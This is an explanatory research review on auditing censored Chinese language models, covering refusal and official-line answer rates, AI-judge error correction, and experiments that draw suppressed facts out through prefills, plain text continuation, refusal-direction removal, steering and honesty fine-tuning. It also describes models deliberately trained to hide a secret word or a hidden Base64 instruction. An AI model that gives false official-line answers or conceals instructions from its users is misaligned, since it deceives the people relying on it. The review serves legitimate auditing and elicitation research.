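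Both sensitive statements accuse Chinese troops of the same thing and differ only in the city. A tendency to deny anything that embarrasses the government should therefore lower both effects and largely cancel out when they are compared. Reactions to the topic's words or to the longer list should largely cancel out too. Discrimination is the average count with the true statement minus the average count with the false one, so the short list cancels out completely. Testers still need the short list to estimate how often the model accepts each statement.

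Two statements about one event are not enough, since the model might prefer "Beijing" because the city appears more often in news about China. The test should use more pairs, including some in which the capital is the wrong answer. If the discrimination scores for 30 pairs had a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error would be about 0.055, and a mean of 0.25 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.36.

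The false statement can also be the official account, but this changes how to interpret the result. If the model accepts "Nobody died in Beijing in June 1989" more often than the true statement, its discrimination is negative. The model can tell the two apart and reports the official one, which could reflect either evasion or a sincere false belief.

For the same reason, the gap between 0.25 and 0.90 doesn't prove suppression. The model may have seen less accurate text about the sensitive topic, or the sensitive facts may be more obscure. Testers can reduce the problem of obscurity by matching the facts for it and giving the same lists to an uncensored reference model. If the reference model scores 0.85 on the sensitive facts, they are probably not too obscure for models in general, although the censored model may still have learned from different text. If the censored model scores zero,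 it might not know the facts, or it might suppress them as completely on lists as elsewhere.

A discrimination score of 0.25 on lists doesn't show that the list format helped. To check, testers should present the same statements one at a time and ask for a 1 or a 0. If discrimination is 0.05 this way, and the difference holds across many pairs of statements, the list is drawing out something that the direct question doesn't. If both scores are about 0.25, testers can use the direct question and avoid counting errors.

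### Other designs for censored facts

Like randomised response, the crosswise model loses its rationale, because it requires a private fact about the respondent, such as a parent's birthday, and a language model has none. A tester could assign the model a character with a birthday, but the birthday would then be in the prompt, like the supplied coin. The format might still be worth trying, because replying "same" or "different" doesn't openly affirm anything. A tester who knows whether the harmless statement is true could decode each reply directly, without Warner's formula or its extra noise.

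An endorsement experiment measures attitudes, so it needs more adaptation. One version would ask the model to grade otherwise identical student history essays for accuracy, some containing the true sensitive sentence and others the false one. If the model consistently gave higher marks to essays with the true sentence, it would be using the fact without being asked about it. The test doesn't require deniability, but it assumes that the model doesn't react to the topic's words. The difference in marks can't be converted into a probability that the model accepts the fact. A model might also mark down a true sentence because it seemed politically inappropriate for a school essay.

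More of the rationale for third-person questions carries over to a trained model. A tester could ask what historians outside China say about an event. If training taught the model not to assert something in its own voice, it may still be able to report that others assert it. Blandfort and Pawar got less flattering answers when they asked models about AI agents in general, which gives some reason to try this, although the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 9 when the models saw the exact test questions.

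But a model can accurately report what others claim while treating it as false, so the answer may not reveal the model's own position. This matters less to an auditor who wants to recover the fact and can check it elsewhere. The auditor should still ask about false claims, because a model might attribute any criticism of the Chinese government to foreign historians. If it attributes the Beijing and Shanghai statements to them equally often, the third-person question has shown what the model expects foreign critics to say, not recovered a fact about 1989.

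## Audits of what censored open-weight models refuse, distort and answer

Most evidence about how language models evade questions comes from audits, in which researchers ask direct questions and classify the answers. Most audits study Chinese models, because Chinese law requires companies to censor them and anyone can download many of them. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026).

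### Law, filters and weights

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the requirements of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 4, generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, endanger national security or harm the nation's image. Under Article 17, companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. They must also screen for illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it.

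A model that refused every political question would not satisfy the regulators. The Carnegie Endowment, which Pan and Xu quote, reports that inspectors looked for high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, developers test their models on two sets of questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of one set and at most 5% of the other, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. To avoid both refusals and forbidden statements on the second set, a developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers.

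The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news article, found no provision in them on publishing a model's weights. Developers might publish censored weights simply because they use the same models to serve Chinese users.

Post-training can make a model censor its own answers, and the company running the model can add a filter that blocks questions or deletes answers. A filtered answer reveals little about the model, which might have answered truthfully. Researchers can avoid the filter by running the weights on their own computers.

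In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave 10,030 politically sensitive questions to a local copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and counted only 13 clear refusals. The same model was much stricter in Alibaba's web chat.

Local copies can differ from one another too. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained a DeepSeek model to remove its censorship and released the result as R1-1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776. The copy compressed to eight bits per parameter, a common way to save memory, refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the uncompressed copy refused none. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was serving customers the compressed one, a problem it fixed by April 2025.

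### How often models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. Pan and Xu asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu also counted answers that lacked the key facts. These made up about 22% of DeepSeek's responses, about 8% of BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's, and 6–10% of those from the American models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

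These differences could come from Chinese training text or weaker models rather than deliberate censorship. Pan and Xu checked the first possibility by asking the questions in English. Models refused somewhat less, but the change was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. To check the second, they looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that the censored Chinese search engine Baidu covers. The gap was much smaller on these questions, which a difference in capability alone would not explain.

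The study does not show that the law caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Measures took effect, refused least, but Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain this. They queried the models through APIs, so filters may have affected the results.

Refusals can also be hard to interpret, because a model that says it doesn't know something may be telling the truth or evading the question as it was trained to. Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know" in short responses. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, where some apparent refusals to answer questions about political figures were statements that the model didn't know the person.

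Models also refuse some prompts for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics, because many of them asked for something harmful. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) separates political censorship from safety refusals by removing the political content from prompts and checking whether refusals fall.

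### Official-line answers

Naseh and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, with questions on the subjects of articles that Chinese censors had deleted. The questions came from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. After dropping those that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, they kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored.

R1 refused only 2.7% of these questions and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China. It skipped its reasoning whether it refused or answered. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

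This collection shows how R1 evades questions but not how often, because Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 censored. To measure the frequency, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. It censored two thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least censored subjects.

Naseh and colleagues concluded that QwQ-32B had no strong pattern of censorship, but the 13 cases they report include only clear refusals. When Casademunt and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a later model from the same company, it gave far more false answers than refusals. QwQ-32B may therefore also have given answers that repeated the official line, which a count of refusals would miss.

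Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues that answers following the official line have replaced refusals in successive generations of Qwen. He asked four models 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the answers from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (pure propaganda). The average scores exclude refusals.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average official-line score |
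|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The evidence for this trend is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The fall from 25% to 0% amounts to four questions, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Refusals had also risen before they fell. Nobody checked the perfect scores against human judgments, and Gemini labelled two of the larger Qwen3.5 model's answers as resembling refusals.

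Frank has stronger evidence that refusals are a small part of Qwen's evasion. Human reviewers examined Chinese-language answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the oldest of these models. They judged that 94% already used the Party's framing, and they found no refusals.

An audit that only counts refusals can be badly misleading. If a developer retrains a model to repeat the official line wherever it used to refuse, its refusal rate falls to zero but it still withholds the same facts. Its users may be worse off, since they can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing. Such an audit can also rank models in the wrong order. In Frank's tests, GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused 12% of the time in Chinese but answered accurately the other 88%, so by refusals alone it would look more censored than Qwen2.5-7B.

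Small sets of questions also cause errors. Frank compared how often models censored questions about China with how often they censored matching questions about Western countries. One pair covered the killings at Tiananmen and at Kent State University. With eight questions of each kind, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 censored those about China 88 percentage points more often. With 32 of each, the difference was 9 points. Baidu's ERNIE censored the Western questions 50 points more often in the smaller set, but the questions about China 74 points more often in the larger set.

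### Content in the reasoning but not in the answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, which auditors can compare with the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from censored articles. They used DeepSeek's own API, so the company's filters could have affected the results. Only 12 requests produced no answer. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight came back empty.

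In another 72 cases, about 11% of the total, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. This did not happen with any of 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. The omissions were more common for particular events than for general themes.

These 72 cases show that the model, or something between the model and the user, steered the answer away from the topic, but not that R1 knew the withheld facts. The topic words were already in the question, so the reasoning could repeat them without adding any information. To show suppressed knowledge, an auditor would need to find a correct fact in the reasoning that was in neither the question nor the answer.

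Qiu and colleagues also fed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its response as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "data" were often missing from R1's actual answers. But "dimension" and "core" were missing too, which suggests that V3 simply wrote in a different style. V3 is also censored. Naseh and colleagues found that it evaded about 13% of the questions they had collected for R1, so its responses are a poor guide to what an uncensored answer would contain.

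### Finding topics without a list

These audits all start from topics someone already expects a model to evade. Rager and colleagues search for other topics. They begin the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let the model finish the list. They then have it write six requests about each new topic, submit those requests separately, and record the topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half. They use each forbidden topic as a starting point for another list.

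The method was tested on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose developers have published its safety training data. It found 30 of the 36 topics that the model was trained to refuse, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 31. Asking the model directly to list its forbidden topics found 28. The method had a much larger advantage on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, where it found refusals about Taiwan, protests and human rights that asking directly missed.

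Naseh and colleagues had found censorship in only 0.15% of this smaller model's responses to their 10,030 questions. The two results may differ because Rager and colleagues searched for topics that this model refuses, while Naseh and colleagues reused questions that the full R1 had censored. An auditor may therefore miss much of a model's evasion by testing it with questions selected for another model.

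The search detects only refusals, so it would miss a topic on which the model always gives the official line. It also requires access that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply, and it doesn't show whether the developer intended a refusal.

### The position in late 2026

In October 2026, Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, published results from hundreds of open-ended questions about China. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. Not all did so consistently. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the main areas of documented abuse.

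Chinese models favoured official positions more when Ozerov asked in Chinese than in English. Telling models they were working for a company in the United States generally made their answers less favourable to China. Requiring yes/no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and made models more likely to reason about which response the tester expected. Some indirect survey designs also restrict replies to a word or a number, so they could have the same effect.

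Ozerov scores answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable), and readers can choose whether to count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out. The choice matters most for models that often refuse. A model that refuses two thirds of the questions and averages −0.3 on the rest would score −0.1 overall if refusals count as 0, +0.57 if they count as +1 and −0.3 if they are left out.

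The German company Aleph Alpha published another audit on 28 September 2026, using 967 hand-picked questions on topics that are sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's Czech article *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17–41% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

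Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in these results because it sells AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign systems. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) reports that the company also launched its own open-weight model around the time of the audit. Claude, an American model, also fell short 30% of the time, so some of the shortfall among Chinese models may reflect the questions or a strict definition of balance.

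Interpretic AI has a similar interest, since it publishes a version of Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed. It tested the original and modified models in Chinese on 113 of Pan and Xu's sensitive questions. An AI judge, which the company does not name, classified 98 of the original model's answers as censored and 4 of the modified model's. According to the anoni.net article that describes the test, no independent replication had been found by 1 November 2026.

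### How AI judges count evasion

A refusal is easy to recognise, but deciding whether an answer repeats the official line takes judgment. Auditors with thousands of answers usually have another language model decide. Frank tested this approach on 96 answers, most of them from models whose activations he had edited. A human classified 15 of the answers (16%) as evasive, while Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 32% that way and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45%.

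Gemini flagged 43 answers as evasive, including 14 of the 15 that the human considered evasive. The human had classified most of the other 29 as partly factual, generic or accurate, so Gemini often mistook incomplete answers for evasive ones. A second human rater agreed closely with the first about which answers were evasive, so the disagreement with Gemini was not peculiar to one rater.

An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. If a share e of the answers is evasive, and the judge flags a share s of the evasive answers and a share f of the rest, then

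share flagged = s × e + f × (1 − e),

e = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f).

This has the same form as Warner's estimator for randomised response. In Frank's sample, s is 14/15 (93%) and f is 29/81 (36%). A judge with those error rates would report 36% evasion for a model that never evaded.

These error rates do not apply to other audits. Interpretic's judge flagged less than 4% of the modified model's answers, so it can't have wrongly flagged 36% of them. A judge probably makes more mistakes when answers are vague or incomplete, as many in Frank's sample were. People therefore have to classify some of the answers from each audit, preferably from every model and topic. In Frank's sample, judges almost always agreed on how to classify answers about Tiananmen but often disagreed on answers about the Uyghurs.

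Gemini also assigned Frank's official-line scores for Qwen, so the scores may be too high for answers that were merely incomplete. But overdetection doesn't fully explain the scores, because Gemini gave the same models about 1 on matching questions about Western countries.

### Suppressed or absent

A model may give the official line because it doesn't know the facts or believes the official account. Audits can provide some evidence of suppression by getting the same model to state the facts under other conditions. GLM-Z1-9B, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, although it evidently knew the answers.

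But a difference between languages does not prove that a developer trained the model to hide anything. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, asked Mistral Medium, a French model, about the camps in Xinjiang. The model denied their existence in 69 of 70 Chinese answers but never in French or English. Mistral has no obvious reason under Chinese law to train its model this way. The model may have learned different accounts from text in different languages.

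Training data is an especially plausible explanation for models' answers on the topics that auditors choose. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated text in an open training corpus, and its share is far above average among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, according to the companion website *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* The official account may therefore dominate the training data on these subjects.

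Aleph Alpha suggests that models can also learn the official line from one another. It found that line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model made by Nvidia. About 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples used in the model's further training came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Aleph Alpha did not retrain the model without those examples.

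Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting model evaded 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. The 30 examples probably suppressed what the model knew about Taiwan rather than erasing it. The evasion also spread to other topics sensitive in China, so a model may evade topics that its developer never targeted.

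A related model's answers can also suggest what a censored model knows. DeepSeek's V3 contributed to R1's training. Of the 10,030 questions that R1 censored, V3 answered about 87% without refusing or giving a stock reply, so R1 probably knew something about most of these subjects. But Naseh and colleagues did not check every V3 answer for accuracy, so the comparison can't show that R1 knew a particular fact.

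In tests, R1 summarised and translated sensitive articles without censorship. It therefore doesn't evade every time it encounters a sensitive word, which is encouraging for indirect questions that present the topic as part of another task. However, the articles supplied the facts, so these tests don't show that R1 would provide them from memory.

### Who supplies the ground truth

To judge whether an answer is false or incomplete, auditors must compare it with an account they trust. Pan and Xu listed the essential facts for each question. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to include the facts that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. Their automated scoring agreed with human judgments of accuracy 83% of the time.

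This works for facts that people can check in public records, but many audit questions are not about such facts. Ozerov's measure includes whether an answer portrays the Chinese government favourably "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", and Aleph Alpha asks whether answers are balanced. A model can score badly on either measure without stating a falsehood or withholding anything it knows, so these audits show whose views a model repeats rather than what knowledge it suppresses.

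Naseh and colleagues count R1's behaviour as local censorship only when American models behave differently. This excludes ordinary safety refusals, but also any evasion that the American models share. Reference models can also be wrong. Perplexity's uncensored R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional reform. The judgement that both claims were incorrect came from another model, GPT-4.1, which Naseh and colleagues used to compare answers.

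An auditor measuring suppressed knowledge should separate documented facts from disputed judgments and check the facts against sources that people can inspect. Even documented events have disputed details. Court records or eyewitness reports can establish that soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing in June 1989, but the number of deaths is uncertain. If a model does not give an exact figure, its answer may accurately reflect that uncertainty.

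## Experiments that draw suppressed facts out of models

Audits record how a model answers ordinary questions. Researchers can test whether the model is withholding facts by changing the prompt, the sampling or the weights and seeing whether the missing facts appear. Casademunt and colleagues compared eight such changes on censored Chinese models. In separate experiments, Cywiński and colleagues chose secrets and trained models to keep them.

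### The testbed

Casademunt and colleagues started with 12 subjects censored in China: Covid-19, the Dalai Lama, Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement), the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Tibet, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and Xinjiang. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each subject. Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores and used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

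In this scoring, a false answer gets about 0, a refusal 50 and an accurate answer 100. A question that Qwen always refused would average 50, so questions that drew falsehoods would be selected ahead of it. Casademunt and colleagues wanted this because they expected that removing refusals would be enough to pass a test made up of questions the model always refused.

The selection does not guarantee that Qwen knows the answers, because a question it always gets wrong out of ignorance would get the lowest score. Evidence that Qwen knows an answer has to come from what it says later.

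To compile the reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims. They removed duplicates and kept only claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and that Gemini 3 Flash judged correct. This left over 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the facts include that he was a main drafter of Charter 08 and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired Charter 08.

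A model answered every question ten times under each condition, at temperature 1. Gemini 3 Flash then gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. It also judged whether the answer stated, omitted or contradicted each reference fact.

The researchers scored these judgments in two ways. The "chat" measures treat each answer separately, which shows what a user who asks once would see. The "interrogation" measures pool all ten answers and count a fact as recovered if the model states it more often than it contradicts it, and as contradicted if the model contradicts it more often than it states it.

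Collecting more answers doesn't always help under the second rule. If a model states a fact in 20% of its answers and contradicts it in 30%, an auditor who keeps sampling will become more confident in the wrong conclusion. To recover that fact, the auditor has to get the model to state it more often.

### What each method recovered

The main test used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Four of the methods change only the text that the model receives:

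- An honesty instruction tells the model before the conversation to be truthful and complete.
- Worked examples fill the conversation with 16 earlier questions, unrelated to China, that the same model answered correctly.
- A prefill supplies the first words of the model's reply, or of the user's next message, and lets the model continue.
- Plain text continuation drops the chat template and gives the model a document to finish, in which an uncensored system is about to answer the question.

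The table counts the two kinds of prefill separately. The other three methods need access to the model's weights or activations. Honesty fine-tuning trains the model on conversations in which a user asks whether the previous reply was honest and gets a truthful assessment. Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations as it writes. The researchers computed this direction from the difference between the model's activations when told to be accurate and when told to be inaccurate. For the third method, they tested versions of the models from which other developers had removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests.

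The table gives the pooled results for ten answers. Facts that the models neither stated nor contradicted make up most of the remainder.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 69% | 22% | 26% | 44% |
| Honesty instruction | 76% | 20% | 27% | 42% |
| Prefilled reply | 77% | 15% | 37% | 36% |
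| Prefilled user message | 54% | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| Plain text continuation | 85% | 8% | 61% | 22% |
| Worked examples | 86% | 8% | 50% | 38% |
| Refusal direction removed | 86% | 9% | 43% | 38% |
| Activation steering | 85% | 10% | 40% | 37% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77% | 17% | 73% | 20% |

Four methods did about equally well on Qwen3-32B, differing by less than the standard errors of 2 to 3 points. Honesty fine-tuning did best on the smaller model, raising the share of recovered facts from 26% to 73%, but it did no better than a prefilled reply on Qwen3-32B. An auditor therefore can't assume that the best method for one model will be best for another, even within the same family.

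Telling the smaller model to be honest had little effect on how many facts it revealed, and its refusals rose from 18% to 35%. Removing the refusal direction helped more, but the model still contradicted 38% of the facts.

Casademunt and colleagues stress that no method eliminated false answers. After fine-tuning, 37% of the smaller model's individual answers still contradicted at least one reference fact, compared with 45% before. The lowest rate for Qwen3-32B was 17%, with plain text continuation. GPT-4.1-mini contradicted a fact in 4% of its answers, although the facts came from its own earlier answers. Judging errors or random variation therefore probably explain some of the Qwen models' contradictions, but not most of them.

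Answer length and limited tuning both affect the ranking. Plain text continuations were much longer than other answers, which gave the model more chances to mention a fact. But length alone would not reduce contradictions, which this method cut by more than half in Qwen3-32B. The researchers chose each method's wording and settings using only ten questions, so a method that did badly might do better with different settings.

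### Larger models

The researchers then tried plain text continuation and worked examples on three much larger models. They left out methods that need access to the weights because the models were too big. In this table, the figure in brackets is the share of facts that the model contradicted more often than it stated.

| Model | No intervention | Plain text continuation | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
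| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26% (25%) | 87% (2%) | 92% (4%) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% (31%) | 92% (2%) | 87% (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% (32%) | 81% (7%) | 67% (20%) |

Without intervention, all three models recovered fewer facts than Qwen3-32B, even though the researchers had chosen the questions because Qwen3-32B answered them with falsehoods. Both methods worked very well on DeepSeek and MiniMax. Worked examples were clearly less effective on Qwen3.5, which still contradicted a fifth of the facts when given them.

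Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training in these models may be shallow and easy to bypass, or that the methods may be strong enough to work on other kinds of unwanted behaviour. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because every model in it was trained to evade roughly the same subjects. A developer who expected auditors to use worked examples could also train a model to keep evading after a long conversation.

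### Whether the facts came from the model

None of the methods gave the models the facts they were tested on. The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the censored subjects, and the prefills only rephrased the question. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the recovered facts must have come from the models' own knowledge. They also found that training data written by Qwen models generally worked better than data written by Claude, so the models were not simply copying an American model.

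This argument is strong for specific details, because a model is unlikely to guess that Charter 77 inspired Charter 08. It is weaker for general claims, where the question can suggest the answer. For example, one test question is about the restrictions on Tibetan Buddhist practice that human rights groups have reported. A model that had never read such a report might still guess that the authorities had closed monasteries and detained monks, and some of its guesses would match reference facts.

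In plain text continuation, the document gives the model a further hint by presenting the first answer as censored and introducing a more objective one. The model can infer from this that the next passage should criticise the government. Questions about restrictions or protests that never happened would test whether the model relies on the hint, but the 90 questions include none.

The honesty data used for fine-tuning contains no hint about Chinese politics, so suggestion is a less likely explanation for the rise to 73%. But training on honesty may not be the explanation either, because fine-tuning on Alpaca also made the models more truthful. Alpaca is a set of ordinary instructions and answers with no special emphasis on honesty. The honesty data still worked better than Alpaca.

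Another test counts against the idea that any further training weakens the censorship. The researchers kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with new ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model. Training on this version gave no improvement over the original model. The researchers suggest that the original Alpaca answers, which came from a Western model, may have moved the Qwen models towards non-Chinese values. If so, the models may have changed which account they prefer to give, without becoming more honest in general. These comparisons used only the ten development questions, so they are suggestive at best.

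Qwen3-32B became much more truthful when the earlier conversation contained worked examples of factual questions, but random chat also had this effect. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and declined at 32. Casademunt and colleagues think that most of the effect comes from filling the context, perhaps because the model learned to evade mainly in the first reply of a conversation. DeepSeek-R1 may have reacted to the content too. Its written reasoning often contained a remark that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, followed by a decision to answer the sensitive one.

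An auditor testing whether a model has learned a fact doesn't need to care much whether a method increases honesty or weakens evasion. If the model produces a specific, correct detail that nobody supplied, it had already learned that detail. The difference matters when the auditor can't check the answer, because a model that has only stopped evading may be no more honest than before.

### Invented detail and disputed facts

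The published transcripts contain many invented details. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B how the authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives after he won the Nobel Peace Prize, one elicited answer said that they had detained his wife, "Liu Xiaoyu". His wife is the poet Liu Xia. The judge counted nine reference facts and no contradictions in this answer. Another answer called her "Zhao Weigui", and the judge counted eight facts and one contradiction in it.

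The judge checked each reference fact separately, so an answer could earn credit for saying that his wife was under restrictions even if it got her name wrong. An invented detail didn't reduce this credit unless it contradicted a fact on the list. The judge considered the whole answer when it assigned honesty scores, so these two answers received only 20 and 25 out of 100.

The headline result is less impressive when judged by the honesty score. Fine-tuning raised the average share of reference facts that the smaller model stated in a single answer from 14% to 52%, but the model's honesty score rose only from 17 to 40. The model stated far more of the facts, but its answers were still seriously incomplete or wrong. An auditor would also want to know what share of the claims in each answer is true, which a count of recovered facts can't measure.

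A model that invents a name may not know the real one, may recall it poorly, or may be suppressing it. Asking the same question several times can help distinguish these cases, because a model that knows the name should give it more often than any other. If it gives six different invented names in six answers, that would suggest it is guessing. This check can fail if censorship training specifically suppresses the correct name.

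Some of the reference facts are also open to dispute. One, about a police operation at a Hong Kong metro station in August 2019, is that the lack of a transparent investigation "further entrenched public suspicion". This is a judgment about what caused people's distrust. A model could know everything that happened at the station and still disagree, but the scoring would count that as contradicting a known fact.

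The reference facts were also written by one American model and checked by another, so a mistake that both models had learned would go undetected. GPT-4.1-mini's score of 98% on the pooled measure shows that its answers are consistent with one another, not that they are 98% correct. If a method mostly added interpretations instead of documented events, its results would be much weaker evidence that it had uncovered suppressed knowledge.

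### Models with a planted secret

Cywiński and colleagues avoided disputes about the truth by choosing the secrets themselves and training models to keep them. One model, described earlier, conceals the user's gender. Another gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. They built both from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model.

The third model, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, receives a request along with an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. The model follows the hidden instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but refuses to reveal it.

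A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and allowed it one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the instruction. They gave it "standard" conversations, in which the audited model used its secret to answer an ordinary request, and "direct" ones, in which someone tried to make the audited model reveal the secret.

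The black-box methods that worked best for direct conversations were prefilling the start of the model's reply and having the model continue the user's next message. With either method, the auditor identified the gender or the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time.

The white-box methods searched the model's activations for words or concepts connected with the secret. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that researchers can try to interpret. Both helped the auditor identify the gender and the hidden instruction, but less than prefilling did.

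No single method worked well on direct questions about the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, so the model avoided it even after a prefill. Combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language was more successful. In this respect, the model resembles a censored model that avoids particular names but can still describe the event.

An earlier draft of the study reported much better white-box results for the secret word. The researchers had trained that model without any unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret. When they added ten times as much ordinary chat to the training data, the advantage disappeared. Tests on planted secrets can therefore make a method look better than it would be on a model with more varied training.

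The results also carry over poorly to censored models. Having the model continue the user's message was one of the two best methods for extracting planted secrets, but it reduced the number of facts recovered from both Qwen models. Qwen3-32B usually completed the message and then wrote a censored reply to it. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words.

Prefilling the reply helped only modestly with censored facts. A planted secret is typically a word or short phrase that has to come straight after the prefill, whereas a censored answer can run to several paragraphs and return to the official line at any point. In one transcript, the prefill restated the question about Liu Xiaobo's relatives, and Qwen3-32B completed the sentence with "were treated in accordance with relevant laws".

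By contrast, filling the context with examples was among the best methods for censored models but barely helped with planted secrets, even though the examples used for planted secrets showed an assistant revealing secrets. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this was because their models could not take in enough examples. The best method can also differ when the model hides an ability instead of a fact. Hofstätter et al. (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, hid a coding ability in a model and found that only fine-tuning brought it out.

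### Refusing without recalling the secret

Cywiński and colleagues offer an explanation for why their white-box methods did worse on direct questions. A model needs to use the word "gold" internally to choose a good hint about it, but to refuse a request to reveal the word, it only needs to recognise the request. If it refuses without calling up the word, its activations contain nothing about "gold" for a researcher to find.

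The results fit this explanation. In standard conversations, the auditor guessed better in most settings when it had information from the activations than when it had only the conversation. Information from the original model, before it learned the secret, generally did not help. But the researchers did not directly test whether the model had retrieved the secret before refusing. The two kinds of conversation also differ in other ways, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

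Official-line answers may work the same way. In one of its ordinary answers about Liu Xiaobo's relatives, Qwen3-32B wrote only general assurances that the government protects everyone's rights and had imposed no special restrictions. The judge found this answer contradicted 14 reference facts. The model could have written it without recalling any of them, because the same paragraph could be written about almost any dissident's family. A contradiction is therefore not evidence that the model recalled the facts when it answered.

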